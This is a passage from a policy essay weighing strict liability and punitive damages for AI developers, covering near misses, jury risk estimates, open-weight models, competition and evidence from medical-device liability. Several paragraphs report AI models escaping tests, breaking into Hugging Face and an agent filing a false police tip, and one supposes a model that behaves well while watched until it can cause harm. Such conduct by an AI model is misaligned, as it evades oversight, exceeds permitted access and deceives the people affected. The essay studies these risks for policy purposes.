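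Suppose N is $6 billion and the system causes two accidents that each do $50 million in harm. The first has an EP of 1 and the second has an EP of 0.2, so the average is 0.6. The first plaintiff would receive $5 billion in punitive damages and the second $1 billion, for a total of $6 billion. The larger award goes to the plaintiff whose accident reveals more about the danger.

The proposal works only if near misses are common enough. In the earlier example, a developer worth $50 billion that caused a $500 billion catastrophe would leave $450 billion of the damage unpaid. The table shows how much the developer would have to pay for each near miss to make up the difference. The calculation treats each year separately, ignores ordinary compensation for the near misses, and assumes that the $100 million precaution halves both kinds of accident.

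| Near misses for every catastrophe | Punitive award for each near miss | Developer's annual saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $4.5 billion | $250 million |
| 10 | $45 billion | $250 million |
| 2 | $225 billion, of which it can pay $50 billion | $75 million |
| None | None | $25 million |

If there are ten or more near misses for every catastrophe, the developer has the right incentive and pays for the precaution. If there are only two, it lacks that incentive and does not pay for the precaution, because it could not afford the punitive award any more than the damages for a catastrophe. Weil accepts this limit and suggests that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as they do with drugs.

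### Are there enough near misses?

The incidents of 2026 provide some support for Weil. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) describes the stolen data as fairly harmless because it was answers to a cybersecurity test, but notes that a similar attack could hit a more sensitive target. In *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) argues that the breach involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which would also contribute to the worst scenarios. Anthropic, Meta and Google have had comparable accidents, so near misses in which models escape from tests no longer look rare.

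Other dangers may give no such warning. A group that uses a model to make a biological weapon might succeed on its first serious attempt, and a model that can recognise when people are watching might behave well until it has a chance to do serious harm. Nobody can calculate the ratio in the table, because no AI catastrophe has happened yet.

Someone also has to notice a near miss. According to Porcaro, OpenAI took almost a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. According to Kahn, Anthropic disclosed its agent's false police tip months after the event, apparently because it had only recently found the tip in its logs. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose any known rogue-agent incidents immediately. Weil's proposal would need a similar rule, because a developer facing a $4.5 billion award would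 have a strong reason not to search its logs.

Developers might also eliminate the near misses and leave the catastrophic risk in place. Weil concedes this in the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and relies on the formula's measure of relatedness to address it. The pharmacy accident shows how difficult that measure would be to apply. The cheapest way to prevent the overwriting is to lock the dose field, but that would not make the underlying model less dangerous. Training the model to stop before irreversible actions might reduce both risks. A court could therefore reasonably order the developer, but not the integrator, to pay punitive damages for the same accident, though it would need good evidence of what the training would have achieved.

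### Can a jury estimate the risk of extinction?

The damages in Weil's formula depend most on the risk of human extinction, which is also the least certain number. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, Weil imagines a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction. The first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths and the second to about 8,000. At $10 million per life, roughly the value American regulators use, the total is $81 billion. If the jury instead accepted an expert's estimate of 1 in 10 million for extinction, the total would be $9 billion.

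Weil replies that juries already put figures on harms such as pain and suffering, and that their errors matter little if awards are as likely to be too high as too low. That would be true if developers could pay every award. Suppose juries are equally likely to award $10 billion or $90 billion in the same kind of case. The average award is $50 billion, but a developer worth $50 billion would pay only $30 billion on average, because it could not pay more than $50 billion of a $90 billion award.

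Existing American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil admits that no precedent bases them on injuries that never happened. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. A $4.5 billion award for a near miss that caused $40 million in harm would be more than 110 times the compensation. A statute could remove the recklessness requirement and give developers fair warning, but it could not remove the constitutional limits on punitive awards.

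In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) also raises the constitutional problem, and doubts that developers could learn from such erratic awards which risks to reduce. Developers might decide that good lawyers were a better investment than safety research. Trout would instead make them pay the government a fee before each large training run, based on the risk of catastrophe. Experts would estimate that risk in a regular survey, with a scoring method that rewards honest answers, and the government could spend the money on safety research.

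If the same idea applied to the $50 billion developer, the annual fee would start at $450 million and fall to $225 million once the developer took the precaution. The developer would pay for the precaution even without a near miss. This is a considerable advantage over punitive damages, although the survey would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities as a jury. A legislature willing to rewrite the law of punitive damages would probably do better to charge the fee, because it could apply the same estimate to every developer and correct it each year.

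### Medical implants and their suppliers

The best evidence that liability can discourage useful products comes from medical implants. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied what happened after Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients with Vitek implants sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. Some suppliers responded by refusing to sell to implant makers.

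Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that problems with those products would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36% relative to other devices. The decline affected large and small firms, and grew as more suppliers withdrew. Patenting by American firms also fell relative to patenting by foreign firms, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. The effect extended beyond patenting, as US Food and Drug Administration approvals of new implants also fell in relative terms.

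The suppliers themselves were hardly affected, because implants were a small part of their business. Galasso and Luo found no significant fall in the suppliers' polymer patents, even at DuPont. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers that did not design or make implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost society at least $4.1 billion a year, but their estimate does not subtract any benefit from safer products or fewer failures.

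Like DuPont, a frontier developer sells a general-purpose input to many industries and could stop selling to a risky one without losing much revenue. The pharmacy integrator, with its $2 million, resembles Vitek. Galasso and Luo expect the problem to arise in AI, where harms are hard to predict and many product makers are small. The families' claims against Google in the Character.AI cases already follow this pattern.

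The comparison does not hold for safety. DuPont sold a standard material and told implant makers that they were responsible for testing their own products. A frontier developer can change how its model behaves, often for every customer at once, so liability can encourage it to improve the model as well as withdraw it. The study is good evidence against making developers pay for every mistake an integrator makes, but weaker evidence against making them pay for dangers in the model itself.

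### Malpractice reform and product liability

Other studies suggest that liability can encourage innovation. In a 1993 study of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore estimated that average liability costs raised a firm's research spending relative to sales by 15%. At very high liability, the effect on innovation became negative. They compared different firms at one time, so firms that did more research may have had higher liability costs because they made riskier products.

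Galasso and Luo (2017) used changes in state law, which makes a causal interpretation more convincing. When states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice claims, patenting of medical devices fell significantly on average. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits have less reason to buy devices that prevent injuries. By analogy, a pharmacy chain that had to pay for harm caused by wrong doses would want an AI agent with a locked dose field, and integrators would compete to supply one.

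More innovation does not necessarily mean fewer injuries. In a 1996 study of elderly heart patients, Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan found that reforms directly limiting doctors' liability reduced medical spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Apparently some of the extra care doctors had been providing was of little use to patients. AI developers could react similarly to stricter liability, by adding warnings and refusals that protect them in court but make their models less helpful.

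Janet Currie and Bentley MacLeod studied American births from 1989 to 2001 and found that complications increased when states capped damages for pain and suffering, but fell when states restricted joint and several liability. One explanation is that joint liability had let doctors rely on a wealthier hospital to pay. That strengthens the case for letting a developer that has paid for an entire loss recover money from a careless integrator.

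Malpractice law requires proof of negligence, so these studies do not show how strict liability would affect AI developers. Doctors usually have insurance that pays the whole claim, and their premiums often depend more on their specialty than on their own record. A large developer that bears most of its own losses would have a stronger reason to respond to liability.

In the most recent study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) found a more moderate result than the one on implants. They combined records of lawsuits and new product launches by leading medical device firms. After a lawsuit, both the defendant and other firms selling the same type of device became less likely to launch new products. Launches of other types of device did not fall, and neither did patenting. If AI companies responded similarly, a lawsuit over a pharmacy agent might delay other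 pharmacy agents without slowing AI research in general.

These studies suggest that moderate liability can direct research towards safety, and that large, unpredictable liability can make suppliers leave a market. They do not support the claim that stricter liability always stifles innovation. None of them measures whether liability prevents catastrophes.

### Would strict liability end open-weight models?

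Strict liability would be hardest on developers that give their models away. A developer that sells access to its model for $10 billion a year could cover $200 million in expected liability by raising its prices 2%. A developer that publishes the weights for free can't do this, and it also loses control of the model once people have downloaded it. The ARCH Act gives such developers a special five-year rule, but even under that rule the risk might be too great for a university or a small company.

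Supporters of stricter liability can reply that if publishing a free model creates $200 million in expected harm, someone bears that cost even if the developer does not. Altman has warned that powerful open-source models will bring a "tidal wave of cybersecurity problems", though his company, OpenAI, competes with those models.

But open models also have benefits that their developers are not paid for. Researchers can examine them, hospitals can run them without sending patients' records to another company, and start-ups can build on them cheaply. If developers must pay for harm to strangers but earn nothing from the benefits to strangers, they will publish too few models. This strongly supports limiting strict liability to dangerous capabilities or catastrophic harm, but only weakly supports exempting all open models, since the most capable ones could do the most damage and nobody can recall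 them.

Weil also acknowledges that victims may struggle to collect damages from a foreign developer with few assets in their country, and suggests treaties under which countries' courts would enforce one another's judgments. Until such treaties exist, strict liability could discourage domestic open models while leaving equally dangerous foreign ones in use.

### Effects on competition

On its own, strict liability would give smaller companies a cost advantage, although critics also fear that only rich companies could afford it. With a 0.1% annual chance of causing a $500 billion loss, a developer worth $500 billion expects to pay $500 million a year. A rival worth $50 billion that creates the same danger expects to pay only $50 million. The smaller company's costs are $450 million a year lower because it would leave most of its victims unpaid.

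Insurance requirements could shut small firms out. Shavell noted in a 2005 article that they can keep firms with few assets out of an activity even when their participation would be worthwhile. If every developer had to buy $500 million of cover at a premium of 2%, each would pay $10 million a year. Google could easily afford that, but Imbue, one of the start-ups that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses, had annualised revenue of less than $10 million in 2025.

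Weil would make the required cover depend on how dangerous a system's capabilities are, so a company whose model poses little danger would need little insurance. Weil also argues that an industry able to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums that match its risks. That answers the objection for companies at the frontier, but a new company trying to reach the frontier would still need much more capital than it does now. A legislature has to decide whether the competition from new companies is worth the risk of another developer that cannot pay for a disaster.

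Strict liability might also push developers into their customers' businesses, as Kahn notes. If the developer has to pay $40 million whenever an integrator forgets to lock the dose field, and the integrator can reimburse only $2 million, the developer may prefer to sell its own pharmacy agent. It could then lock the field itself and keep the integrator's profits. Patients might well be safer, because one firm would control both the model and its permissions. But pharmacies would have fewer suppliers, and the market might lose integrators that understand pharmacies better than the developer does.

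The developer could take less drastic steps, such as inspecting integrators' products, requiring them to lock dangerous fields, or requiring them to buy enough insurance to reimburse it. A law that held developers strictly liable only for dangers in the model, and integrators for their own work, would give developers less reason to take over, but it would also revive some disputes about which firm caused the accident.

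### Delayed benefits and higher prices

Releasing models later also delays their benefits. Suppose a medical model would save 1,000 lives a year, and its developer waits six months for better safety tools. In that time, 500 fewer people would be saved, a loss of $5 billion at $10 million per life. To be justified, the wait would have to reduce the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe by at least one percentage point. If the chance was only 0.1% to begin with, even eliminating it would not justify the wait.

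Weil replies that liability does not force anyone to wait. If a model's benefits far exceed its risks, customers should be willing to pay prices that cover the developer's liability, and AI should progress at roughly the same pace. Liability would slow development only where the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is where caution makes sense. This argument is persuasive when buyers receive most of the benefit, but less so for a model that helps scientists discover cheap medicines, because future patients cannot pay the developer today.

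Victims may also end up paying for their own protection. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could greatly increase what people pay to insure against injury, and that the gain in safety might not be worth it. In the pharmacy example, $200 million in annual harm remains after the developer improves its training. If, for illustration, lawyers and administration add 50 cents to every dollar of compensation, the pharmacies' customers could end up paying $300 million a year in higher prices. If ordinary health and disability insurance adds only 15 cents, the same cover would cost $230 million. Strict liability would then have to prevent at least $70 million more harm each year to leave patients better off. This comparison matters more for products whose customers are also the likely victims than for catastrophes, whose victims may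 never have bought anything from the developer.

### Data that could settle the dispute

The data needed to judge strict liability for ordinary accidents could exist within a few years, because Vietnam's strict liability for deployers and the EU's new product liability rules offer natural tests. Researchers could use Galasso and Luo's method to compare AI products that a new rule covers with similar products that it doesn't, before and after it takes effect. They would need to count injuries per million uses and new products. The results would favor strict liability if injuries fell substantially and new products kept appearing, and would count against it if injuries per use stayed the same while new products fell by a third, as implant patents did.

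Comparing American states would be less informative about frontier developers, which generally sell the same models nationwide, but it could still be useful for studying pharmacies and integrators that operate in a single state. Insurers' data would also help, particularly on whether premiums fall when a firm adds a safeguard and whether firms then add more.

For catastrophes, it would be most useful to know how small failures relate to large ones. Compulsory incident reports could show how often near misses happen and whether developers fix their causes. Laboratories could also test part of Weil's formula directly. They could train a model to stop before irreversible actions, then measure whether this reduces both everyday mistakes, such as overwriting a dose, and severely harmful actions in simulated attacks. If both fell, punishing near misses would be a sensible way to reduce catastrophic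 risk. If only everyday mistakes fell, developers could avoid the punishment without making their models much less dangerous.
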